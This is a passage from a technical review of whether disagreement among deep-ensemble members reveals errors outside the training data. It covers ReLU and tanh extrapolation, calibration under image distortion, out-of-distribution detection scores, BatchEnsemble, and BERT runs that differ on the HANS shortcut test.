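Averaging hardly helps either. Even with unlimited members, the average's expected squared error would be only 3% lower than a single member's at x = 6 and about 0.01% lower at x = 20.

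The example favours the networks in one respect. A real member's last straight piece has to fit a stretch of the curve, and the line joining the cubic's values at 3 and 4 has a slope of only 37. Members with a similarly low slope would fall below the curve sooner. The learned noise variance is no safeguard against this error, because it is another output of the same network. Beyond the data it also follows a straight line, passed through a function that keeps it positive, so it either keeps growing or falls towards a small minimum, whatever the size of the error.

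The spread in the table rises with the error, so ranking these inputs by spread would put them in the right order. But the spread would rise in the same way if the true function continued as a straight line from x = 4, and the average would then have no error. The spread depends on the distance from the data and how much the networks' slopes vary, so it can't show whether the true curve bends.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) tests this on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from a centre point. At radii outside the training range, an ordinary ReLU ensemble had an error of 2.42 and a ratio of 0.09, which appears to be disagreement divided by error. If so, the ensemble's average missed the true value by about eleven times the spread among its members. The paper's explanation is that all members continue along straight lines in the same direction. It also tests an ensemble whose networks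 compute r exactly before fitting the function, which builds in the function's symmetry. That symmetry supplies the answer at unseen angles, where this ensemble's error stayed below 0.05, with a ratio of 1.85. At unseen radii its error was 4.88, twice that of the ordinary ensemble, and its disagreement was no more reliable.

Members can also share an error within the range of the training data. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) fits networks to scattering amplitudes from particle physics. With one hidden layer of 32 units, the members and their average had the same bias, which was largest at high amplitudes, where examples were sparse. Training ten times longer did not remove the bias, but it almost disappeared with three layers of 128 units. A larger network may therefore remove a shared error where there are some data to fit, but beyond the data it would still depart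 from the cubic in a straight line.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), ten networks learned to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. On five simulations held out from training, the two-standard-deviation bands should have contained 95% of the true values, but they contained 42% on average and only 5% in the worst case. One network had trained badly and had more than twice the others' error. The researchers kept it because it disagreed with the others, but the bands were still far too narrow.

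### Units that level off

The straight lines come from the ReLU unit, so a different unit gives a different extrapolation. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Far from the data, every tanh unit is close to one of these limits, so the network's output settles at a constant, as *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions* proves. Networks trained from different seeds settle at different constants, so the spread between their outputs also levels off.

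Suppose the tanh networks in an ensemble trained on the cubic level off at an average of 90, with a standard deviation of 5 (these figures are also invented). The error is 910 at x = 10 and 7,910 at x = 20, but the spread is 5 at both points and would still be 5 at x = 2,000. A ReLU ensemble's spread at least keeps growing with distance. The difference matters in practice because some models of atomic forces use tanh units.

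At x = 20, the ReLU average is 832 and the tanh average is 90. The difference of 742 is more than nine times the ReLU ensemble's spread. Both kinds of network could fit the training data well, so this difference is part of the uncertainty about the prediction. A deep ensemble's spread doesn't include it because all the members use the same type of unit.

Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the target function. Networks with tanh units could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. A two-layer network of units that square their input could extrapolate a quadratic, but a four-layer network of the same units failed because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Choosing the right unit requires knowing roughly what the function looks like beyond the data, which is usually what one wants to find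 out. Most popular alternatives to ReLU make little difference. Leaky ReLU and Swish, for example, approach ReLU's shape for large inputs and so also end in straight lines.

### A gap between two stretches of data

An input can lie outside the training domain and still have data on both sides. In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) trained 20 networks on noisy samples of sin 4x, with inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, and compared their predictions from −3 to 4. The networks disagreed most beyond the two ends of the data. They agreed more closely in the gap between 0 and 1, although they had no training examples there either. Madras and colleagues warn against trusting the predictions in the gap as well, and say that this extrapolation may be harder to detect.

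This is probably because the data constrain the members at both edges of the gap. A smooth curve that must match the data's height and slope on each side has little freedom in between, while a curve past the last point is constrained at only one end. The members' predictions in the gap may even be accurate, because sin 4x makes just one smooth arch there before it falls to its value at 1. But if the true function had a tall spike at 0.5, the training data, the predictions and their spread would all be the same.

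The networks were also tiny, with two layers of three tanh units and 22 parameters, for 200 training points. They could bend in few different ways, and the members of a heavily overparameterised ensemble might disagree more in the gap. The experiment shows that networks can agree between data points without evidence, but not how often large networks do so.

Madras and colleagues used the ensemble to check a method that needs only one trained network. The method finds changes to the weights that barely affect the training loss and measures how much they would change the prediction at a new input. On four tabular datasets, the correlation between this score and the spread of predictions from 20 networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. To the extent that the score reproduces the spread, it will also fail to flag gaps in the training data that the networks all fill in the same way.

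Measuring the distance from a new input to the nearest training input is more direct and would flag the gap at once. It works less well when each number in the input is ordinary and only the combination is new. In another test, Madras and colleagues added columns that were weighted sums of two existing ones, then broke this relationship in some of the test data. Their score detected the broken cases better than three versions of nearest-neighbour distance. So distance and disagreement (or an approximation to it) can each find unfamiliar inputs that the other misses.

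Recent papers differ on whether disagreement among ensemble members can be assumed to reveal extrapolation. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) uses the variance among three seeds as a standard score for extrapolation, reasoning that members agree on valid queries and disagree on others, and names the computation required as the method's critical limitation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on learned substitutes for engineering simulations, points out that disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs, so whether it detects unfamiliar inputs needs testing in each application. The second position fits the evidence from these curves much better.

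### Classifiers far from their data

A ReLU classifier computes one score per class, and these scores also follow straight lines far from the data. The last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities proportional to e raised to each score, so only the differences between scores matter. Suppose the score for class A exceeds the score for class B by 0.5 for every unit of distance along some ray. The probability of A is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20.

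Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove the general version in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number drives the network's confidence in some class towards 100%. The proof requires that no two classes' scores have exactly the same slopes in any linear region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only makes the overconfidence appear farther from the data. *Know Your Limits* (2020) likewise concludes that uncertainty estimates from ReLU classifiers do not reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs.

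In this limit, averaging becomes voting. If three of five members end up certain of A and two of B, the average gives A 60%, and the mutual information is 0.97 bits, a strong warning. If all five end up certain of A, the mutual information is zero and gives no warning. Unanimity is likely when the training data separate A from B along that direction, since every member then learns that A's score rises faster. The members can disagree more easily in directions that the data constrain little.

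The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, such as prices or sensor readings. Pixel values have a maximum, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the opposite behaviour for images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards the best constant answer, which is the single output that would minimise the training loss if it were given for every input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training labels, and for a network trained on squared error, it is the average label. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers.

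Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produce internal signals that align poorly with the directions the trained weights respond to, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. This leaves the contribution of the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input, which together produce roughly the best constant answer. Their supporting theory, for a simplified network, assumes inputs of bounded size, so it does not contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem. Within a linear region, each score is the sum of a constant and a part that depends on the input. Continually scaling up the input makes the input-dependent part dominate, and confidence rises. If the input stays the same size but its content becomes strange, that part may fade and leave the constant.

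This drift has known exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same to networks trained to estimate age, though blurring the photographs moved predictions towards the constant, as expected. The noise made the networks predict higher ages, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

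Kang and colleagues examined single networks, but their finding fairly clearly matters for deep ensembles too, because the best constant answer depends on the labels and the loss, which all members share. If every member drifts towards that answer as inputs become stranger, their disagreement shrinks. Suppose the average age in the training data is 35 and a badly blurred photograph shows someone aged 80. Members that have all drifted to 35 are wrong by 45 years with almost no spread. With ten equally common classes, each member would give every class a probability of about 10%. As with the hidden coin, the entropy of their average would then be high, which is a clear warning, but the mutual information would be close to zero.

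Even the entropy is useful as a warning only if the classes are reasonably balanced. If 95% of the parts in a factory's training data are sound, the best constant answer is "95% sound", which has an entropy of 0.29 bits. If a strange image led every member to give this answer, it would look like a routine pass.

Kang and colleagues propose exploiting the drift by choosing a training task whose best constant answer is cautious. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, guessing any one class earns −3.5 on average, so networks that drifted towards the constant answer abstained more often on unfamiliar images. This method works without disagreement between members, but the designer has to check that the best constant answer is cautious. With the same rewards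 and the factory's 95% of sound parts, always answering "sound" earns 0.75 on average, so a network that had lost all information about its input would still pass the part.

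## Image classifiers on altered and unfamiliar images

An image can lie outside a classifier's training domain in two ways. A blurred photograph of a dog still has a correct label, so we can measure the classifier's accuracy on such images. But if the classifier was trained only on dog breeds, no label is correct for a photograph of a jellyfish, and the best it can do is give an uncertain output. Deep ensembles became known for doing well on both kinds of image. Later experiments confirmed most of the gains, but also suggested that disagreement among the members contributed less to those gains than people had assumed.

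### Early successes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The entropy of the average prediction rose as they added networks to the ensemble, as it should when none of the ten classes fits. The main competitor, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network many times with random units switched off and averages the results. This method still gave almost certain predictions for some of the letters. Larger ensembles also gave less confident predictions when they were trained on house numbers and tested on photographs, and when they were trained only on ImageNet's dogs and tested on other objects.

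The letter "I" was an exception. The members agreed on it more than on any other letter because it looks like a 1. Nothing in a collection of digits distinguishes the two shapes, so almost any network trained on digits will mistake an "I" for a 1, and training another from a different seed is unlikely to reveal the error.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) then ran a much larger test in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, comparing ensembles of ten networks with several other methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They altered the test images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. The correct labels stayed the same, so they could compare each method's confidence with its share of correct answers.

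They measured this match with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sorted the predictions into groups by confidence and took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. If a classifier is 80% confident about each of 100 images and gets 60 right, its ECE is 0.2.

With mild distortion, most of the methods had similarly low calibration errors. As the distortion grew, the ensembles outperformed the other methods in both accuracy and calibration. Temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant chosen on familiar images, worked well on similar images, but its calibration error rose sharply on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the gain, and increasing them to 50 helped a little more.

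The ensembles did best in the comparison, but every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the images became more distorted. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) follows the same protocol with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and gives figures for CIFAR-10 at the heaviest distortion.

| | Accuracy, unaltered images | ECE, unaltered images | Accuracy, heaviest distortion | ECE, heaviest distortion |
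|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |

The ensemble's expected calibration error on distorted images is about a third lower than the single network's, but about thirty times its own error of 0.007 on unaltered images. The ensemble was right on 57.5% of the distorted images, and if it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 78%. An engineer who had measured the error on unaltered images before deployment would have had no reason to expect so large an increase.

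Disagreement between the members, measured by mutual information (which Zamyatin and colleagues call Jensen–Shannon divergence), rose from 0.037 to 0.176 on the distorted images, a factor of about 4.8. Total uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the average prediction, rose by a factor of 4.4, so disagreement grew only slightly faster.

### Why different seeds help

The usual explanation for the ensembles' advantage comes from *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective*, by Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019). As Zamyatin and colleagues summarise it, networks trained from different random starts reach solutions that differ in the functions they compute as well as in their weights. Methods that need less computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout, explore only small variations around a single solution.

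Two measurements can check whether the members of an ensemble differ. One is the share of images on which two members choose different classes. The other is the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Zamyatin and colleagues trained small digit classifiers and found that independently trained members disagreed on a substantial share of images and had low cosine similarity.

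This shows that the members differ enough for averaging to be useful, but not that their disagreement detects unfamiliar images. That further claim would hold only if disagreement provided information that we could not get from one network's confidence.

### The control for members' own uncertainty

Abe and colleagues tested this further claim with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. Most of their shifted images were fairly ordinary. CIFAR10.1 and ImageNetV2 are new test sets that other researchers had collected using the original procedures, and CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes images from ImageNet. The team also used artificially distorted images.

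For each image, they needed to separate the members' disagreement from the uncertainty that each member expressed by itself. They measured the uncertainty of a list of probabilities as

U = 1 − Σ p²

which is the chance that two labels drawn at random from those probabilities would differ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability. With this measure,

U of the average = variance among the members + average U of the members

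where the variance is summed over classes. Suppose two members give class A probabilities of 90% and 70%, and class B the rest. Their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. The ensemble gives A 80%, so its uncertainty is 0.32. The remaining 0.02 is the variance.

Abe and colleagues first confirmed the well-known finding that the variance tends to be higher on shifted images. They then grouped images by the members' average uncertainty and compared the variance on familiar and shifted images within each group. The two were almost identical, and in every comparison the difference was a few per cent, or not statistically significant, or both. If unfamiliarity itself made the members diverge, the shifted images should have had a higher variance even when the members were equally unsure.

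An invented example shows how the variance can rise overall without rising in any group.

| | Members' average uncertainty | Variance | Share of familiar images | Share of shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy images | 0.05 | 0.01 | 90% | 60% |
| Hard images | 0.50 | 0.15 | 10% | 40% |

The average variance is nearly three times as high on the shifted images (0.066) as on the familiar ones (0.024), but only because the shifted set contains more images that are hard for each individual member. Hard images have the same variance in both sets.

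The variance can still serve as a warning, since it rises when the images change. The shift makes individual members less confident, and their disagreement rises too. But the control casts doubt on the idea that disagreement provides a second, independent warning, because a single network's confidence would give much the same information, if less precisely. When the members are confidently wrong together, both their disagreement and their individual uncertainty are low.

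This also weakens the case for the common practice of treating the variance among members' predictions as epistemic uncertainty and the members' average uncertainty as aleatoric. An unfamiliar image should raise epistemic uncertainty even when aleatoric uncertainty stays fixed. Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference behaves this way in an example where they could calculate it, but the ensembles did not. They therefore advise against interpreting ensemble members as random draws from a true Bayesian posterior.

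### Several small networks or one wider one

For the Brier score, disagreement measures the gain from averaging, even if it is not a special signal of unfamiliarity. The variance of the networks' predictions on an image exactly equals that gain, as we saw with the arithmetic of squared errors. Abe and colleagues asked whether one larger network would improve on the same images.

They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of similar design. The two had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR10.1. They then calculated, image by image, how much each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1, about what one would expect from two ensembles, or two single networks, of equal quality. An ensemble of a different design, VGG-11,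 gave similar results when they matched it with the wide network.

Small networks disagree mostly on images that a bigger network would classify better. This fits the random-feature theory, in which the average of many ensemble members matches one very wide model. It also suggests that disagreement is unlikely to reveal errors that a better network of the same kind would still make.

Abe and colleagues then tested whether ensembles are more robust than their performance on familiar images would predict. Among single networks, accuracy on a shifted test set closely follows accuracy on the original one, so a line fitted to many networks can predict a network's shifted accuracy from its original accuracy. A model has "effective robustness" if its shifted accuracy is above that line.

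Suppose networks that score 90% on the original images typically score 70% on the shifted ones, and each extra point on the original set goes with two extra points on the shifted set. An ensemble that raises the original score from 90% to 92% should then score 74% on the shifted images. That improvement is already expected from the higher original score, so averaging would have added robustness of its own only if the ensemble scored clearly above 74%.

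For the real lines, Abe and colleagues used 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10, covering 32 designs, and 78 trained on ImageNet. The ensembles fell on the same lines as the single networks, and when the researchers fitted separate lines to the two groups, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. They also found no advantage for ensembles in the Brier score or the logarithmic loss after accounting for the score on familiar images.

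A network's ECE on familiar images hardly predicts its ECE on shifted ones, so the calibration comparison used a related measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. With this measure, the relationship was strong enough to use, although the ImageNet networks split into two groups with different trends. Ensembles were again no better calibrated on shifted images than single networks with similar calibration on familiar images. Even an ensemble that mixed four different designs did no better than the trend for single networks.

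Ovadia and colleagues also tried larger networks, but found that doubling the number of filters, the small pattern detectors in each layer, didn't improve accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy distortion. Doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the number of weights, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many. Abe and colleagues also compared models of equal quality, whereas Ovadia and colleagues didn't choose their larger network to match the ensemble on familiar images. The two results are compatible if making a network somewhat larger often fails to make it as good as an ensemble.

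Abe and colleagues concede that such a match can be hard to achieve, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. They object to the belief that ensembling fixes the weaknesses of single networks on shifted data.

### Estimating the shared error from two networks

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, give a different account of why averaging works. They trained 3,000 networks, with 100 seeds for each of 30 combinations of design, width and dataset. They object to the standard argument for averaging, that an ensemble has a lower loss than the mean loss of its members. They argue that nobody deploys the mean of several losses, so an ensemble is only worthwhile if it beats its best member.

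On any single image, at least one member gives the right class at least as much probability as the average does. Over a whole test set, however, the members each give the right class a high probability on about the same number of images, and a low probability on about the same number, though not always on the same images. Wang and Wang call this distributional equivalence. They compared all 4,950 pairs among 100 networks on 1,000 test images and, using a standard statistical test, found a significant difference in almost none of them.

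Given this property, they prove that the ensemble's loss over the test set is no higher than that of any member, for a simplified version of the networks that always gives the right class a probability of 0 or 1. The proof is closer to the standard argument than they suggest. Convexity still ensures that the ensemble's loss is no higher than the members' mean loss. Distributional equivalence adds that all members have the same loss over the test set, so the mean loss is also the best member's loss.

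More usefully, Wang and Wang show that two networks are enough to estimate the lowest loss that even a very large ensemble can reach, which is set by the error the networks share.

The explanation uses a network's shortfall on an image, which is 1 minus the probability it gives the right class. Wang and Wang's version of the Brier score is the square of this shortfall. If the seeds are independent, the expected product of two networks' shortfalls on an image equals the squared shortfall of an infinite ensemble. When the two networks have the same average probability, Wang and Wang's formula is equivalent to averaging these products over the test set. Three invented images show what the calculation measures.

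| Image | Shortfall of network 1 | Shortfall of network 2 | Average of their squares | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One wrong | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.08 |
| Both wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Averaging could reduce the loss from 0.38 to about 0.30 at best. Most of that reduction would come from the second image, which one network classifies correctly. Almost all the remaining loss comes from the third image, which both networks misclassify.

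Three images would be far too few in practice, but the same method could be used on a larger labelled sample from a new source, such as distorted images. With only two networks, it would show how much of the error on those images more members could remove. The algebra requires independent seeds and correct labels, but it doesn't require the images to resemble the training data. Wang and Wang's main experiments use only ordinary test images, so they don't measure how much distortion raises the error that more members can't remove.

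They also argue that enlarging a network raises the average probability given to the right class, while adding members leaves that average unchanged and only smooths out the variation between seeds. This is consistent with the finding that both improve predictions on the same images. Smoothing helps on images where small networks' predictions vary between seeds, and a larger network can often learn to classify those images.

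### Images of classes that were never in the training data

When an image belongs to none of the classes, accuracy and calibration do not apply. Researchers instead test whether an uncertainty score can separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A common measure is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for separation no better than chance and 1 for perfect separation.

The other common measure, FPR@95, is closer to how one would use a detector. It is the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images score below it and pass. A perfect detector would have an FPR@95 of 0%, and one whose scores carried no information would have an FPR@95 of 95%.

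Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 of ImageNet's classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images. The sets ranged from images of similar ImageNet classes outside the 200 (Near-ImageNet-200) to nature photographs from iNaturalist, medical images and random noise.

Besides the entropies and the mutual information, they used a score called energy. It uses the class scores v as they are before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

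energy = −log Σ exp(v)

Suppose a network gives two classes scores of 10 and 8 for one image, and 3 and 1 for another. Both images get probabilities of 88% and 12%, and therefore the same entropy. The energy is −10.1 for the first image and −3.1 for the second, so it shows that the second triggered a much weaker response overall. This is useful if unfamiliar images weaken the signals inside a network, as Kang and colleagues observed.

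| Score | iNaturalist, AUROC | iNaturalist, FPR@95 | Near-ImageNet-200, FPR@95 | Mean FPR@95 over nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.896 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 62.1% |
| Entropy of the average | 0.911 | 57.2% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.917 | 52.3% | 80.4% | 57.5% |
| Mutual information | 0.820 | 90.1% | 84.2% | 78.8% |
| Energy of one network | 0.908 | 46.2% | 82.6% | 47.7% |
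| Average energy of the members | 0.924 | 40.1% | 80.5% | 43.4% |

Mutual information is the only score here that measures disagreement alone, and it is the worst in every column. On iNaturalist, the mutual information of five networks missed 90.1% of the unfamiliar images, while the entropy of a single network missed 59.2%.

The mutual information has an AUROC of 0.820, but at a threshold that 5% of the familiar images exceed, it detects only about 10% of the iNaturalist images. The AUROC looks better because most familiar images are easy and the members agree on them almost perfectly, so a typical unfamiliar image has higher mutual information. But the members disagree even more on a minority of hard familiar images than on most unfamiliar ones, which makes the threshold too high to detect most unfamiliar images.

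### When disagreement fails and when it works

The mutual information is large only when the members are individually confident but prefer different classes. On most unfamiliar images, each member was unsure, so the members could rarely disagree confidently. Xia and Bouganis conclude that the mutual information failed because the average entropy already identified unfamiliar images well.

Suppose every member, when shown an unknown bird species, divides its probability evenly among the same eight kinds of bird. The average entropy is 3 bits and the mutual information is zero. On a familiar but ambiguous photograph, half the members give "husky" 95% and "wolf" 5%, and the other half do the reverse. The average entropy is 0.29 bits and the mutual information is 0.71 bits. A detector based on disagreement would therefore flag the familiar photograph and miss the unknown bird.

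Xia and Bouganis also compared images with the same average entropy, much as Abe and colleagues had done with their measure of uncertainty. At a given average entropy, the mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, was similar for familiar and unfamiliar images. Photographs of textures were a partial exception. The networks disagreed slightly more on them, and the entropy of the averaged prediction detected them better than the average entropy did. On most of the other sets, adding the disagreement to the average entropy made little difference to detection or made it slightly worse.

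The clearest exception was ImageNet-O, on which the mutual information did best. Its makers selected unfamiliar images that a trained ResNet classified confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were also confident on these images, which made it possible for them to disagree. They point to a similar result in machine translation, where disagreement revealed when models confidently copied their input instead of translating it.

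The images were chosen because one network misclassified them with high confidence, so confidence was bound to look like a poor detector on them. The result still shows that disagreement between networks can add information when single networks are overconfident but their mistakes depend on the seed. It would add nothing if they were all overconfident and made the same mistake, as with the letter "I".

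### Why averaging the detectors still helps

Averaging the members' scores improved detection, although using their disagreement as the score did not. With either entropy or energy, the average over five members did better than a single network on iNaturalist and on the mean of all nine sets. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each member's score as a classifier that separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Different members misjudge different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors, as it does when the task is to name the object.

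A detector's performance can vary much more across seeds than the network's accuracy does. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of the image network DenseNet121 on ImageNet. The copies' accuracies ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%, but their FPR@95 on iNaturalist ranged from 55.7% to 61.0% when the score was each copy's highest class probability. For another detector, RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of a network's internal signals, they report a range from 46.6% to 84.7% across five seeds on one set of unfamiliar images.

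Training makes the members behave much alike on familiar images, so their accuracy there doesn't indicate which seed will produce a good detector of unfamiliar ones. The seed can also change which of two detection methods performs better. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, RankFeat beat energy on one seed and lost to it on two others.

They average the networks' class scores or internal signals before applying the detector, instead of averaging the detectors' outputs, and report better and more stable detection. Both approaches use an ensemble to reduce noise from random seeds and don't rely on its members disagreeing about an unfamiliar image.

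In the table, switching one network from entropy to energy reduced the mean FPR@95 from 62.1% to 47.7%, while training four more networks and averaging their entropies reduced it only to 57.5%. Someone with a limited budget would therefore gain more from changing the score than from training an ensemble, though using both gave the best result. On the ImageNet classes most similar to the training classes, every method failed to detect at least four out of five unfamiliar images.

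### Cheap substitutes with nearly identical members

Running five networks costs five times as much as running one, which has encouraged people to look for cheaper ways to obtain several members. BatchEnsemble is a popular one. All members share a table of weights W in each layer, and member i multiplies it entry by entry with a small table of its own:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

The vectors rᵢ and sᵢ hold one number for each row and each column of W, respectively. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so four separate members need 4 million, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000 numbers in total.

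BatchEnsemble uses much less memory than a deep ensemble, but its members are all rescaled versions of the same weights. Zamyatin and colleagues found that this limits how much the members disagree, as measured by mutual information. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, BatchEnsemble's mutual information was 0.002, against 0.037 for a deep ensemble. Under the heaviest distortion it was 0.008 against 0.176, and on images of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes, it was 0.010 against 0.277. BatchEnsemble's calibration error under the heaviest distortion was 0.308, close to the single network's 0.323. In the small digit classifiers, its members almost never chose different classes, and their weights had a cosine similarity of about 1.

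The test was fairly small. The original BatchEnsemble study used larger networks and much longer training, and reported stronger results. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to scale. They suspect that the larger networks' capacity explains those results more than the ensembling does, but the original study did not report how much the ensemble members disagreed.

A test on tables and time series was more favourable: Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found that BatchEnsemble broadly matched deep ensembles. In one experiment, they trained networks to predict Californian house prices after removing the examples with extreme values of two important features, then included those examples in the test data. A single network's typical error rose from about 0.1 to 0.54, on a scale where prices run from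 0 to 1. The typical errors of BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble rose only to about 0.18.

Averaging helped outside the training domain in this case. The ensemble's squared error was only about a ninth of the single network's, so most of the single network's error must have come from its seed. The variance among the members also rose enough to be a strong warning, from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble and from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble. The deep ensemble's larger rise was not the more accurate indication of error, since a variance of 0.386 corresponds to a spread of 0.62, more than three times the ensemble's typical error. On a second dataset, about diabetes, the same procedure barely changed the errors or the variance among members.

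BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical on images, and ensembles built from a large pretrained network may also lack variety. Engineers usually adapt such a network by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller dataset, so every fine-tuned copy would start from the same pretrained weights. In the experiment on paths between trained networks, those that shared a starting point stayed in one valley of the loss and differed less in their mistakes. Fine-tuned copies of one network would therefore probably disagree less than the members of the deep ensembles of image classifiers described above, which started from random weights.

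## Language classifiers that learn a shortcut

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network can still differ widely outside the training domain. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested 100 such copies of the language network BERT. The copies gave nearly identical answers on sentences like those in the training data, but on sentences where a common shortcut fails, some were right more than half the time and others almost never.

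A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can identify the animal from the ground alone. Such a classifier may be confidently wrong about a cow in the desert, because the cow and the sand are both familiar and only their combination is new.

### One hundred runs on the same data

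The task was natural language inference, in which the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, a collection called MNLI, the two sentences tend to share many words when the first implies the second. A classifier can therefore do fairly well with the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap.

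Each run started from the same pretrained BERT and fine-tuned all its weights on MNLI. The seed determined only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

On 9,815 new MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 runs were wrong on the same 526 pairs. A run with 84% accuracy makes about 1,570 mistakes, so these pairs account for about a third of its mistakes. Some of them have doubtful labels, and others require counting or knowing how long a forearm is. Voting among these runs could not correct the shared mistakes, even though the pairs come from inside the training domain.

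McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, which includes 15 types of sentence pair in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Guessing would score 50%, and a run that always followed the shortcut would score zero. The table shows the five types on which the runs differed most and the five on which nearly all runs failed.

| First sentence → second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
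|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% |
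| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned → The managers heard the secretary | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned → The doctors resigned | 0% | 3% | 0% |
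| The senators paid in the office danced → The senators paid in the office | 0% | 2% | 0% |

On the other five types, the best run scored between 13% and 42%.

HANS also contains matching pairs in which the second sentence does follow from the first. Every run scored at least 99% on the passive sentences among these pairs. The runs evidently labelled almost any passive sentence "entailment", so a test containing only these pairs would have suggested that they handled passives perfectly.

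The wide differences in the first five rows are surprising for runs that shared a pretrained start. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' later analysis of the same 100 runs. They found that the runs that handled the word-overlap sentences relatively well and those that failed on them lay in separate valleys of the loss. A shared pretrained start therefore does not guarantee that fine-tuned copies learn the same function.

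### What a vote does to accuracy and to disagreement

Suppose 80% of seeds produce a member that follows the shortcut and 20% produce one that does not. On a sentence where the shortcut fails, a single member is right 20% of the time. For a majority of five to be right, at least three members must have avoided the shortcut, which has probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

So voting reduces accuracy from 20% to 5.8%. The chance that all five members agree on the wrong answer is 0.8⁵, or 33%. They disagree in nearly all other cases, so disagreement gives a warning about two-thirds of the time.

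| Seeds that learn the shortcut | One member right | Majority of five right | Members disagree | All five agree on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 94% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 94% | 3% |
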